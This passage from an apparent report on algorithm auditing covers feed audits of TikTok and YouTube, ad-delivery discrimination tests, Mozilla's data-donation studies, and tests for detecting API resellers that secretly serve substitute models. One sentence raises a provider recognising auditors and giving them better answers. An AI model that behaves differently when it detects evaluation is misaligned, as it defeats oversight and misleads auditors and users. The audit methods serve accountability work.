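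Other audits vary this design to suit the question. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) clones a trained TikTok account, so that the copies share a history and differ only in which feed control they use afterwards. This is a good way to test a button such as "Not Interested", which many users suspect does very little. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) uses bots with no history to examine what YouTube's French news section offers a new user. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) has each bot read 20 news articles on other websites, then checks whether the bot's YouTube homepage has changed.

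### What TikTok recommended

The accounts in the election study received 284,093 recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues scored each account from −1 to +1, as the share of its political videos that favoured Republicans or attacked Democrats minus the share that did the reverse. If TikTok treated the parties alike, a Republican account might score +0.4 and a Democratic account −0.4, which add up to zero. The actual scores added up to about +0.2.

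Republican accounts saw about 11.5 percentage points more material from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5 points more from the other side than Republican accounts did, most of it attacks on Democrats. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw.

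Popularity could have produced the same pattern without any political bias in the algorithm, so the team simulated 48 feeds that chose videos by likes, comments, followers and similar measures. None produced a skew as large as TikTok's, and most leaned Democratic. Republican videos did better on four of the measures, but the best combination of those four accounted for only 5.7% of the gap.

A bigger problem is that the Republican channels used for training were more often independent creators, and the Democratic ones more often politicians in office. TikTok may have more videos to recommend to an account that seems to like independent creators than to one that seems to like politicians, whatever their party. Matching the channels by followers and likes doesn't remove this difference, which the researchers acknowledge. The experiment shows that the two kinds of training led to unequal feeds,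 but it can't separate the effect of the training videos' politics from that of their style, and it gives no evidence that TikTok intended the result.

The study is also less precise than the number of videos suggests, because videos shown to the same account are correlated. The margin of error depends mainly on the number of accounts, which was 323.

The results of a feed audit are also unlikely to hold for long, so it is best read as a measurement of one platform over a few months. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 68 accounts and found that on US politics the feed drifted towards videos opposed to an account's own stance, whereas earlier reports had described a push to the right. The paper suggests that events in the country may explain the drift. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated older TikTok audits and found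 that their results reproduced poorly and soon went out of date.

### Whether scripted accounts behave like people

Most test accounts follow a fixed script, as *AutoLike* (2025) points out. They might like every video with a certain hashtag or always play the next video in line. But people get bored, skip ahead, and arrive through links from friends. If a bot that accepts every suggestion ends up watching extremists, that is weak evidence that a person would too.

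Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They chose 125 viewing histories, each 120 videos long, from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans on a commercial research panel. Of these, 93 came from people who watched a lot of far-right material, though such people accounted for only about 1% of all the histories in the panel.

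For each history, four bots signed in to YouTube and watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. After that, the first bot watched the person's next 60 videos, the second always took YouTube's top suggestion in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage. The researchers ran the experiment two or three times for most histories, because YouTube gives slightly different recommendations even to identical accounts.

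The bots that followed YouTube's suggestions watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for people with centrist habits and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. On a scale where the standard deviation across videos was 0.08, the regression estimate of the gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top suggestion and 0.016 for random picks from the sidebar. A second experiment switched bots from a far-right history to a centrist one. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, although a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

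An ordinary sock-puppet audit of the same accounts might have shown, correctly, that YouTube recommends partisan videos to people who watch them, but it would have missed that those people went on to choose stronger material themselves. Records of real viewing show what people watched but not what YouTube offered them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' design covers both, so it provides much better evidence about whether recommendations make viewing more extreme.

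The experiment still doesn't isolate what people would choose to watch if YouTube had never recommended anything. The researchers subtract the partisanship of the recommended path from that of the real one and call the difference "user preference". But the real histories came from people who were using YouTube with its recommendations switched on, and earlier suggestions may have led them to some of those far-right channels. The experiment shows only that following the suggestions from a given point leads to milder viewing than the person's actual path.

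The study also had practical limits. It covered only desktop viewing, and the bots did months' worth of watching in two or three days. YouTube had changed its algorithm substantially in 2019, so the result doesn't rule out problems with the earlier version. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that YouTube works differently for viewers who are not signed in, which is a reason for caution about audits whose bots never log in.

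The objection applies less to the TikTok study, because TikTok chooses the next video, so a passive bot behaves more like a real user there. But a real Democrat could swipe past the attack videos, and TikTok might then show fewer of them. The team also surveyed 1,008 TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing plenty of content from their own side. This fits the bots' results, although people's memories of their feeds are weak evidence. Some researchers collect records from real users' feeds instead, but then they can't control what the users do.

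### Buying adverts as a test

An auditor who buys adverts doesn't need to imitate users, since the platform shows the adverts to real people and reports who saw them. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names given mostly to black babies were more likely to bring up adverts hinting at an arrest record, but she couldn't tell whether Google's algorithm or the advertisers' bidding was responsible. An auditor who places the adverts controls the bid, the audience and the timing, and so can separate the algorithm's effect from the advertiser's choices.

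In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts, running them at the same time with the same budget and target audience and changing only the content. Adverts for bodybuilding reached audiences that were over 80% male, and adverts for cosmetics reached audiences that were over 90% female. They then advertised real job openings. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, adverts for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and adverts for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% black.

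Facebook reports the sex of an advert's viewers but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. Using North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, they uploaded a list of white voters from one set of areas and black voters from another. Facebook's report of where an advert appeared then showed which group had seen it. They made a second list with the areas swapped so that they wouldn't mistake regional differences for racial ones.

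Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook was only responding to clicks, since men might have been ignoring the cosmetics and women might have been ignoring the dumbbells. They made the pictures more than 98% transparent, so people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. Facebook still delivered the "male" and "female" images to different audiences, which is strong evidence that it classified the images automatically and predicted who would be interested before anyone had reacted.

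Budget also affected who saw an advert. The same advert reached an audience that was over 55% male on a very low daily budget and under 45% male on a high one, probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women and a low-budget advert loses those auctions. An auditor who compares two adverts with different budgets could mistake the effect of budget for an effect of content.

### Separating qualifications from discrimination

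A skewed audience for a lumber job doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. American employment law lets advertisers prefer people with the qualifications a job requires, and Facebook could reply that more of the men in the audience had experience with timber. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) presents a test designed to rule out that defence.

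They advertised pairs of real jobs that needed similar qualifications, at companies or in industries whose workforces differed in gender makeup. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, for example, but Domino's drivers are overwhelmingly male and more than half of Instacart's are female. If men in the audience were better qualified to drive, that would affect both adverts equally. So a platform that chose whom to show the adverts to by qualifications alone should show both to about the same proportion of women.

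The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with a different audience each time.

| Job | Mostly male workforce | More women in the workforce | Facebook runs with a significant skew | LinkedIn runs with a significant skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | Instacart | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
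| Sales associate | Leith Automotive | Reeds Jewelers | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The one LinkedIn result barely passed the significance threshold. If LinkedIn's delivery were perfectly balanced, nine tests at the 5% level would still have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive.

But LinkedIn's good result is also less certain than the table suggests. In one of the driver runs, LinkedIn showed the Domino's advert 474 times to people whose sex the researchers could infer, 233 of them women (49%). For Instacart the figures were 232 out of 426 (54%). The test statistic is the difference divided by its standard error:

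Z = (0.545 − 0.492) / √[0.517 × 0.483 × (1/474 + 1/426)] ≈ 1.6

The test statistic must reach 1.96 for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. But the 95% interval for this gap runs from about −1 to +12 percentage points, so the data are also consistent with a sizeable skew towards women for Instacart. LinkedIn also withheld location, which the researchers needed to infer sex, for between 31% and 44% of the views. The researchers had good evidence of a skew on Facebook, but too little data to rule out a moderate one on LinkedIn.

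Facebook could also argue that the advertiser had unknowingly requested the skew by asking it to find people likely to apply. Imana and colleagues repeated the Facebook runs, this time asking the platform to reach as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each type of job still showed a significant gender skew, which an advertiser seeking only a large audience had not requested.

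These results do not show that Facebook's algorithm uses a person's sex directly, since it may have learned from past clicks that women respond more to Instacart. Imana and colleagues argue that such a prediction is not a qualification and so could not legally justify the skew, though they add that it is unclear whether the law covers advertising platforms at all. The method also assumes that the two jobs in each pair are as similar as they look, which is easy to accept for drivers but harder for engineers at a chip designer and a streaming service.

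The German group AlgorithmWatch reproduced the Facebook findings with European users in 2020. By then Facebook had agreed, in a legal settlement, to stop advertisers from targeting job adverts by age or sex. Ali and colleagues' experiments had already suggested that advertisers could get round such a ban, because changing only an advert's picture changed who saw it. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) therefore examined the pictures that employers choose.

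### Scraping, and what platforms have closed

Scraping means using a program to copy information from web pages as they appear on the screen. In *Empire Amplifier*, scripts controlled a Firefox browser set to Kyrgyz and saved every video that YouTube suggested on the homepage, in search results, beside the current video and in autoplay. The scripts used Selenium, a free program for automating browsers. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 390 tools for auditors, lists Selenium among 43 tools for collecting data.

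Some scraping needs no test accounts. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) recorded Reddit's r/popular feed, which Reddit offers to everyone, for 11 months to study how posts rose and fell. This approach can't show how a personalised feed differs between users.

A scraper breaks whenever the platform redesigns its pages, so researchers have generally preferred an official API, which delivers the same information in a stable form. API access has become harder to get. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), audits of YouTube multiplied largely because its API offered the functions they needed, which YouTube has since withdrawn. In 2023, Twitter and Reddit began charging for access that had been free. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that tight restrictions on TikTok's API are one reason so few people had studied the platform's recommendations.

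Adverts are the exception, because platforms want as many advertisers as possible and give all of them figures on who saw their adverts. An auditor can buy adverts and get the same figures without special permission. Imana and colleagues spent nearly $5,000 on adverts for three pairs of jobs, and repeating the test would cost about that much every year.

Test accounts have no such protection. Most platforms forbid them regardless of what the law allows, and can shut them down at any time. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to collect data until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but TikTok stepped up its bot detection after November 11, so their data end on that date, six days after the election.

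## Collecting data from volunteers: Mozilla's YouTube studies

An auditor whose test accounts keep getting shut down can ask the platform's users for data instead. In data donation, people volunteer records of what a system showed them or did to them. Some install a browser extension that keeps these records, and others request a copy of their data from the company and pass it on. The auditor sees real behaviour, often over months and in many countries, but has little control over who takes part.

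The best-known example is RegretsReporter, a free extension for Firefox and Chrome that Mozilla used in two studies of YouTube's recommendations. The 2021 study counted complaints, while the 2022 study was an experiment and provided much stronger evidence.

### Counting regrets

In 2019 Mozilla asked people for stories about YouTube and published 28 of them. One parent described a 10-year-old who searched for dance videos, was led to videos promoting extreme dieting, and began to eat and drink less. Stories like this can't show how common such experiences are, so Mozilla built its browser extension to count them.

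A volunteer who regretted watching a video clicked the extension's icon and filled in a short form. Mozilla received the video's title, description and view count, along with how the volunteer had reached it, such as through a recommendation or a search. The volunteer could add a comment and a severity rating, and could also send a "trail" of up to five YouTube pages visited in the previous five hours. For everything else the volunteer watched, the extension sent only a running total, which Mozilla needed to calculate complaint rates.

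According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people in 190 countries installed the extension, but only 1,662 reported a video. They sent 3,362 reports from 91 countries between July 2020 and May 2021. Mozilla left "regret" undefined so that volunteers could report whatever had bothered them.

YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos. This headline figure means little on its own. Mozilla also cites a YouTube executive's 2018 statement that recommendations drive at least 70% of viewing time, so recommendations would account for about 70% of the regrets even if people regretted recommended videos no more often than others. The rates are more informative. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched and 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Mozilla calls this a 40% difference, though its own figures give about 45%.

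Even this comparison is weak evidence about the algorithm. People usually search for things they want, so it is unsurprising that they regret those videos less, as Hackett (2021) pointed out in *YouTube video recommendations stir regrets, Mozilla finds*. People who install a tool for reporting bad recommendations may also be quicker to report a recommended video than one they chose themselves.

Forty-one research assistants at the University of Exeter checked about a third of the reports against YouTube's rules. They thought 12.2% of the videos should not be on YouTube or should not be recommended. Volunteers may have had good reason to regret the other videos, for example because a video had nothing to do with what they were watching, but the headline figures can't be read as rates of harmful content.

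YouTube replied that it had made more than 30 changes in a year to reduce harmful recommendations, and that "borderline" content reached through recommendations now made up "significantly below 1%" of viewing. That is consistent with Mozilla's rate of 13.9 in 10,000, or 0.14%. But it isn't very reassuring, because Mozilla estimates that recommendations drive 700 million hours of viewing a day, and 1% of that would be 7 million hours. YouTube didn't publish its definition of borderline content, so outsiders could not check its figure.

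Volunteers in countries where English is not the main language reported 17.5 of every 10,000 videos, about 60% more than the 11.0 reported in English-speaking countries. Brazil, Germany and France all had rates above 20. A real difference is plausible because YouTube had introduced its limits on borderline content in English-speaking countries first. But Mozilla acknowledges that the result could also come from differences in who installed the extension or how readily they reported videos.

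The margins of error are also too small. Mozilla's intervals of 16.8 to 18.3 and 10.4 to 11.7 are about as wide as they would be if every report were independent, but the reports were not independent because one volunteer could file many of them. Mozilla excluded two people who had filed 231 and 109 reports, but kept one who had filed 65.

### The experiment on YouTube's buttons

For the second study, Mozilla rebuilt RegretsReporter to test whether YouTube's tools for rejecting recommendations work. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned people to six groups with equal probability. Five groups saw a "Stop Recommending" button on every video. In four of these, the button sent YouTube a different signal for each group: a "dislike", a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the person's watch history. The button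 sent nothing in the fifth group, which was the control, and the sixth group had no button.

The data cover 22,722 participants and 567,880,195 recommendations from December 2021 to June 2022. Only 6,147 participants rejected any videos, and they rejected about five each on average. Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person, and analysed about 163 million such pairs. If the two videos were too similar, the pair counted as a "bad recommendation".

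To define when two videos were too similar, Mozilla wrote a policy listing kinds of similarity, such as the same subject, the same political opinion or the same type of undesirable content. Twenty-four graduate students at Exeter then used their judgement to label 44,434 pairs of videos, working from titles and thumbnails and watching the videos when necessary. Each student worked for about 20 hours, or less than 45 seconds a pair. The videos were in 102 languages, and the students used translation tools for some of the languages they couldn't read.

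Mozilla used these labels to train a model to label the remaining pairs. The model estimates the probability that two videos are similar from their titles, descriptions and transcripts, and from whether they come from the same channel. *Sharing our machine learning model for YouTube video similarity* reports an accuracy of about 93%, compared with the roughly 77% that a model would have achieved on the students' labels if it had labeled every pair acceptable. Mozilla concluded that the model was not accurate enough to detect subtle differences between the groups, and used the students' labels for the main comparison.

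The rates in the table come from Tubefilter (2022), and the reductions come from Mozilla's *Does this button work?*. The rates are shares of the labelled pairs, not of participants as Tubefilter described them. Rounding explains the small mismatches between the columns.

| What the button sent | Labelled pairs that were bad | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 39% | |
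| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* concludes that even the best control prevents less than half of bad recommendations. On the summary page, Mozilla goes further and says of whether the controls work that "they really don't", which is hard to reconcile with the best control's 43% reduction.

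The true reduction may have been even larger. For most of the labelling period, Mozilla gave the students pairs chosen to cover a wide range of predicted similarity. As a result, 39% of the sampled pairs in the control group were bad, compared with an estimated 2.3% of all pairs. Mozilla acknowledges that the rates are inflated but maintains that the comparisons between groups are valid. The ranking of YouTube's controls is probably valid, but oversampling bad pairs changes the percentage reduction.

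Suppose that a bad pair was *k* times as likely as an acceptable one to reach the students, in every group alike. The odds of a bad pair in the sample are then *k* times the true odds. For the control group,

0.39/0.61 = *k* × 0.023/0.977, so *k* ≈ 27

For "don't recommend channel", the sample odds are 0.22/0.78. Dividing by 27 gives a true rate of about 1.0%, which is 55% below the control group's 2.3%. This correction is rough because the actual selection was more complicated. The published figures also don't entirely agree, since the students labelled 22% of all pairs bad, which can hardly be the average of five groups whose lowest rate was 22%. Even so, the claim of "less than half" is much less secure than it looks.

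One of Mozilla's results avoids the similarity problem. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. Among people whose button sent "don't recommend channel", the figure was about 0.1%, so the option stopped most but not all recommendations from the channel. Some participants may have returned to the channel through a search, though Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

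### What random assignment settles

The first study is open to the objection that people who complain about YouTube differ from people who don't. In the experiment, people who complain were equally likely to land in any group, so their attitudes can't explain why one control did better than another. Most errors in judging similarity can't explain it either, because if the students or the model wrongly matched certain kinds of video, they should have done so about equally often in every group.

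But such errors still shrink the measured differences, as a judge model's mistakes do in a name-swap audit. Mozilla claims that the effect is small, so the errors favour its conclusion. Participants' behaviour could also have shrunk the differences. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) notes that people could reject a video and then watch others like it, or use YouTube's own buttons as well as Mozilla's. Any control-group member who pressed YouTube's real "not interested" button made a poor comparison, because they were giving YouTube the kind of feedback the study was testing.

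Random assignment also doesn't make the volunteers typical. They were adults who used a desktop browser and cared enough about recommendations to install an extension. YouTube's controls might work better or worse for a teenager on a phone.

The study also can't show what the buttons should do, which was the main point of YouTube's reply. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, the company said that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla had not considered how YouTube's systems work. This is a fair objection to part of the study. One of Mozilla's examples of a bad recommendation is a list of scary opening scenes from horror films, shown to someone who had rejected a list of scary twist endings. That person may have been tired of horror or may just have disliked that video. Mozilla concedes that a single rejection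 perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic.

Still, the reply doesn't explain why a channel should reappear after someone has asked YouTube to stop recommending it, or what "not interested" means. YouTube presents these buttons as the way to manage recommendations, and a person who presses one on a war video could reasonably expect to see fewer war videos.

Liu and colleagues used 140 scripted accounts in August 2022 to test how well the buttons removed whole topics. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the political right, and most then applied a single removal method 40 times. Repeatedly pressing "not interested" removed 88% of the topic from the homepage, while "don't recommend channel" removed 49%. Mozilla had found "not interested" to be the weakest of the four controls.

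The difference in methods helps reconcile the two results. Mozilla's participants rejected about five videos each over several months and went on using YouTube as they liked. The scripted accounts kept rejecting the same topic and watched nothing else in the meantime. "Not interested" seems to work when used that persistently, but most people are unlikely to do so. The scripted test was also small, with only five accounts for each combination of topic and method. The findings on recommendations beside a video are broadly consistent. Mozilla found the controls less effective there than on the homepage, and Liu and colleagues found no significant effect.

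Mozilla had its own interests in auditing YouTube. Its browser, Firefox, competes with Google's Chrome, although Google is also Firefox's default search engine in many countries. Mozilla had campaigned against YouTube's recommendations since 2019, and it told volunteers in its *Privacy notice* that their data would help build "compelling advocacy campaigns". None of this affects the random assignment, and Mozilla published its code and methods in enough detail for others to find the weaknesses. But these interests probably help explain why Mozilla claimed in its summary that the buttons don't work, when it had measured a reduction of 43%.

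### Rally and other browser panels

Mozilla built RegretsReporter for one campaign, but in June 2021 it also launched Rally, a Firefox add-on that let people join studies run by different researchers. Princeton University's *Princeton & Mozilla Launch Technology Policy Research Initiative* presents Rally as a way to study online services that don't share their data. Volunteers chose which studies to join and could leave at any time. A Princeton team used Rally to study misinformation about politics and COVID-19, and a Stanford team studied news reading and adverts. The newsroom The Markup later joined to investigate the tracking code that Facebook places on other companies' websites. With a shared platform, each research team doesn't have to build its own extension and find its own volunteers, which takes much of the effort in such studies.

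Other panels pay their members. *Exposed* (2025), a study of online tracking, used YouGov Pulse, a commercial panel whose members install an extension or a phone app that records the sites they visit. Members earn points for joining and for each full month they stay. Payment brings in people with no particular grievance against a platform, which makes the sample less skewed than Mozilla's. But a list of visited sites doesn't show what a platform offered people, which an audit of recommendations requires.

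An extension can also save copies of pages. *Market or Markets?* (2024) used a 2020 panel whose extension collected browsing history and snapshots of selected pages. The extension removed identifying information before any data left the browser. The consent form warned of "profile pollution", meaning that the extension's activity might affect what websites later showed the participant. The extension uninstalled itself when the study ended.

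### Donated chatbot conversations

By 2026 many donation studies had moved from feeds to chatbots. An auditor can send a chatbot thousands of test questions but can't see what it tells people in private, after months of conversation. Users can get a record of these conversations. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, and OpenAI lets ChatGPT users in and outside Europe export their full history.

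*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used the exported chat histories of 80 people to study ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user for later conversations. An auditor who opens a new account has no such history to examine. The exports also record the time of each message and which model answered. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on a far larger collection of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan.

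RegretsReporter recorded recommendations as they reached the browser, whereas a data export comes from the company's own records. A researcher using a ChatGPT export therefore has to trust that OpenAI left nothing out.

Self-selection also remains a problem, even when researchers pay participants. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 767 of 2,884 eligible people (27%) completed the study and donated their ChatGPT history. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) included only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded casual users. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), researchers compared 237 people who donated their conversations from Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, with participants who did not. Donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and told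 them more about themselves. The researchers corrected for this by modelling each person's chance of donating. This correction depends on measuring the relevant traits, and a survey is unlikely to capture whether someone declined to donate because their chat history was embarrassing.

### Protecting the donors

Auditors tend to need more private data when they want to find out more. In 2021 Mozilla could calculate its rates from a count of videos watched. For the 2022 experiment it had to record every recommendation, along with the time and an installation ID. The extension collected nothing from private browsing windows, and volunteers could inspect their data or ask Mozilla to delete it. Mozilla later released 96 million of the recommendations in its *YouTube Regrets* dataset. The released table leaves out the installation ID and the experimental group, which protects the volunteers but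 also prevents anyone from using the table to rerun the experiment.

Chat histories are much more revealing than lists of videos. The Character.AI study let donors remove sensitive passages before sending anything. The four-country ChatGPT collection uses software to replace names and places with generic labels as soon as the files arrive. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used a data company as an intermediary, so the researchers never received the donors' direct identifiers. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) removed clues, such as where a person lived, from the prompts it quoted.

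Chat histories can reveal personal details even after names are removed. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) shows this with the histories of 1,057 donors from the same four countries. Zaman and Garimella filtered out messages in which people stated their age, sex, religion or similar details, then asked an openly available language model to guess each donor's country, gender and age group from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Country is sometimes easy to guess, since a donor who writes in Portuguese is probably from Brazil. The model also often erred in a consistent way, classifying half of the women as men. Guessing a donor's country and gender helps someone who already has other information about them narrow down who they are, though it isn't enough to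 identify them by itself.

Volunteers' logs are safest when researchers never receive them. *Me Among Us* (2026), a study of donated calendars, processed each person's data in their own browser, showed them the results, and sent nothing from their device unless they then agreed to donate. An auditor could go further and collect only the results of the analysis, much as Mozilla's first extension sent a count instead of a viewing history. But other researchers would then have no raw data to check, and the auditor would have to know what to measure before seeing any of the conversations.

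## Checking that the auditor is testing the model users get

An auditor who sends queries to a named model assumes that this model answered them and that ordinary users would have got the same answers. But the provider may be running a different model, usually a cheaper one, or may recognise the auditor and give it better answers than other users get. Records donated by users are less prone to these problems, but most audits of language models rely on the auditor's own queries.

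### Resellers and the models they claim to sell

Companies that sell access to other developers' models have the strongest temptation to substitute a cheaper model, because they charge for one model and choose which one to run. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. Many of these services' customers live in countries where the developers don't sell access.

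In-depth tests of three popular resellers covered 24 endpoints, each being one model as offered by one service. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right, while the three resellers' versions got about 37%. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint test, in which a classifier predicts which model wrote a set of answers. Three more were suspiciously far from the official model.

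A score of 37% shows that a service doesn't reproduce the official model, but the cause could be a technical fault rather than substitution. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then they don't claim to know what the seller intended. They also chose the three services partly for their popularity, so 11 in 24 isn't an estimate for the whole market. A safety researcher who used one of these endpoints could have judged the official model too safe or too harmful, because some endpoints gave less harmful answers than it did and others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness.

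### Comparing two sets of answers

A fingerprint test works best when the substitute is a model the classifier was trained to recognize. A more general approach is to collect answers from a trusted reference and from the suspect service, then test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops this approach for language models.

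In the main version of the test, the auditor takes 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, and sends each one ten times to the reference and ten times to the service. The auditor then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, counts the positions where both have the same character, and averages the counts separately for pairs from the reference, pairs from the service, and mixed pairs.

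distance = reference average + service average − 2 × mixed average

If the same model wrote everything, mixed pairs should match as well as the others do, so the distance should be close to zero. Suppose the three averages are 12, 13 and 10, which gives a distance of 5. To find out whether 5 is large, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the labels "reference" and "service" at random and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 5 or more, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

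In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77% for changes such as quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Swapping in a different model was easier to detect unless the two were closely related. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that were supposed to be running Meta's Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar. Because Llama's weights are public, the researchers could run the reference models themselves. Eleven endpoints differed from the reference, and Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the Llama model it was supposed to be running about as much as that model differs from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

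Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies. The paper discloses this and states that Together did not see the results before publication. Together's and Microsoft's endpoints passed every test.

Customers rarely send the same prompt ten times, so a dishonest provider might notice an auditor who does. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore send the provider each prompt only once and take their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. A trusted copy of the model, running on the auditor's own computer, answers each prompt 100 times.

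For every answer, the auditor looks up where each word falls in the trusted model's list of likely next words, and scores the answer by how far down the list its words tend to be. The auditor then finds where the service's answer ranks among the 100. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so over 100 prompts about ten of its answers should land in each tenth of the ranking. If 30 land in the top tenth, the service is probably using a different model or a different setting.

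The test can still miss small changes. For two of the three models that Zhu and colleagues tried, it flagged 8-bit copies about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag a service running the original model. The more heavily compressed 4-bit copies were easier to catch. A customer might not care about a difference too small for this test to detect, although it could still matter for rare failures.

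### Honest differences that look like fraud

A test of whether two distributions are equal can correctly detect a difference that an auditor misreads as cheating. When Zhu and colleagues ran Gao's test on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, it flagged a difference every time. The host was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. Once they restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

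Hosts also choose their own temperature, discourage repeated words, add standing instructions and run the model on different software, usually without telling anyone. An honest host may therefore be serving any of many legitimate versions of the model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test to account for this in *API-TAIL*. They reasoned that a host's settings shift all the answers together, whereas sending some requests to a cheaper model produces a few odd answers among many normal ones.

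The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each answer is to it:

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The auditor then finds the temperature at which these scores average about zero, which removes most of the shift, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To decide how many are too many, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible settings and uses the most lenient of the resulting thresholds. In most of the experiments, this threshold was between five and eight such answers in 200.

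Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints that served the Qwen or Gemma model they advertised, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. But when they left out the settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the service run by Alibaba, Qwen's developer, in 27% of audits with short answers, so an auditor could have wrongly accused the company of not serving the genuine model.

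One host was treated as a special case because it openly adds its own instructions. The test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the audit is meant to check. The host is running the right model, but its added instructions mean that a fairness audit of the plain model might not apply to it.

Cheating is harder to detect when a test allows for legitimate differences in settings. Mei and colleagues adapted Gao's and Zhu's tests to accept the same range of settings, and neither detected a service that sent 10% of requests to an older model. Their own test did much better, but it rarely detected the previous Qwen release when that model ran on the developer's platform and gave long answers. In that case it flagged the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the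 substitute.

### Testing models whose weights are secret

An auditor can't run a private copy of GPT or Claude, but can buy answers from the official API and use them as the reference. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions at the edge of what a model knows.

Every good model gives the correct height of Mount Everest, so that question can't distinguish one model from another. On a very obscure question, a model may give a different answer each time. Some questions between these extremes get the same answer from a model every time, and sometimes that answer is wrong. If the official model always gives the length of some minor river as 84 kilometres, and the real figure is 91, the error helps identify the model because other models are unlikely to share it.

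The auditor has the official model propose such questions and keeps the ones it answers consistently under different settings. Because even these answers vary a little, the auditor asks the official model again to measure how often its answers change. For Claude Opus 4.6, they changed on 4.3% of 681 questions. The auditor then puts the questions to the suspect service and flags it if its answers differ from the official model's significantly more often than the official model's own answers would plausibly change.

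Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 commercial models. It caught all 155 substitutions that a provider might have a financial reason to make and raised no false alarms in 16 honest tests. It also raised none in 30 honest tests with varied instructions and temperatures, while Gao's model equality testing raised 29. This comparison is a little unfair to Gao's test, which checks for any change in the answers and should detect one when the instructions change.

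Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints at six resellers and flagged seven, two of them close to the threshold. Six of the seven were supposed to be Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two price levels, and the test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one. This fits the obvious economic motive, but Fang and colleagues rightly treat a flag as a reason to investigate further.

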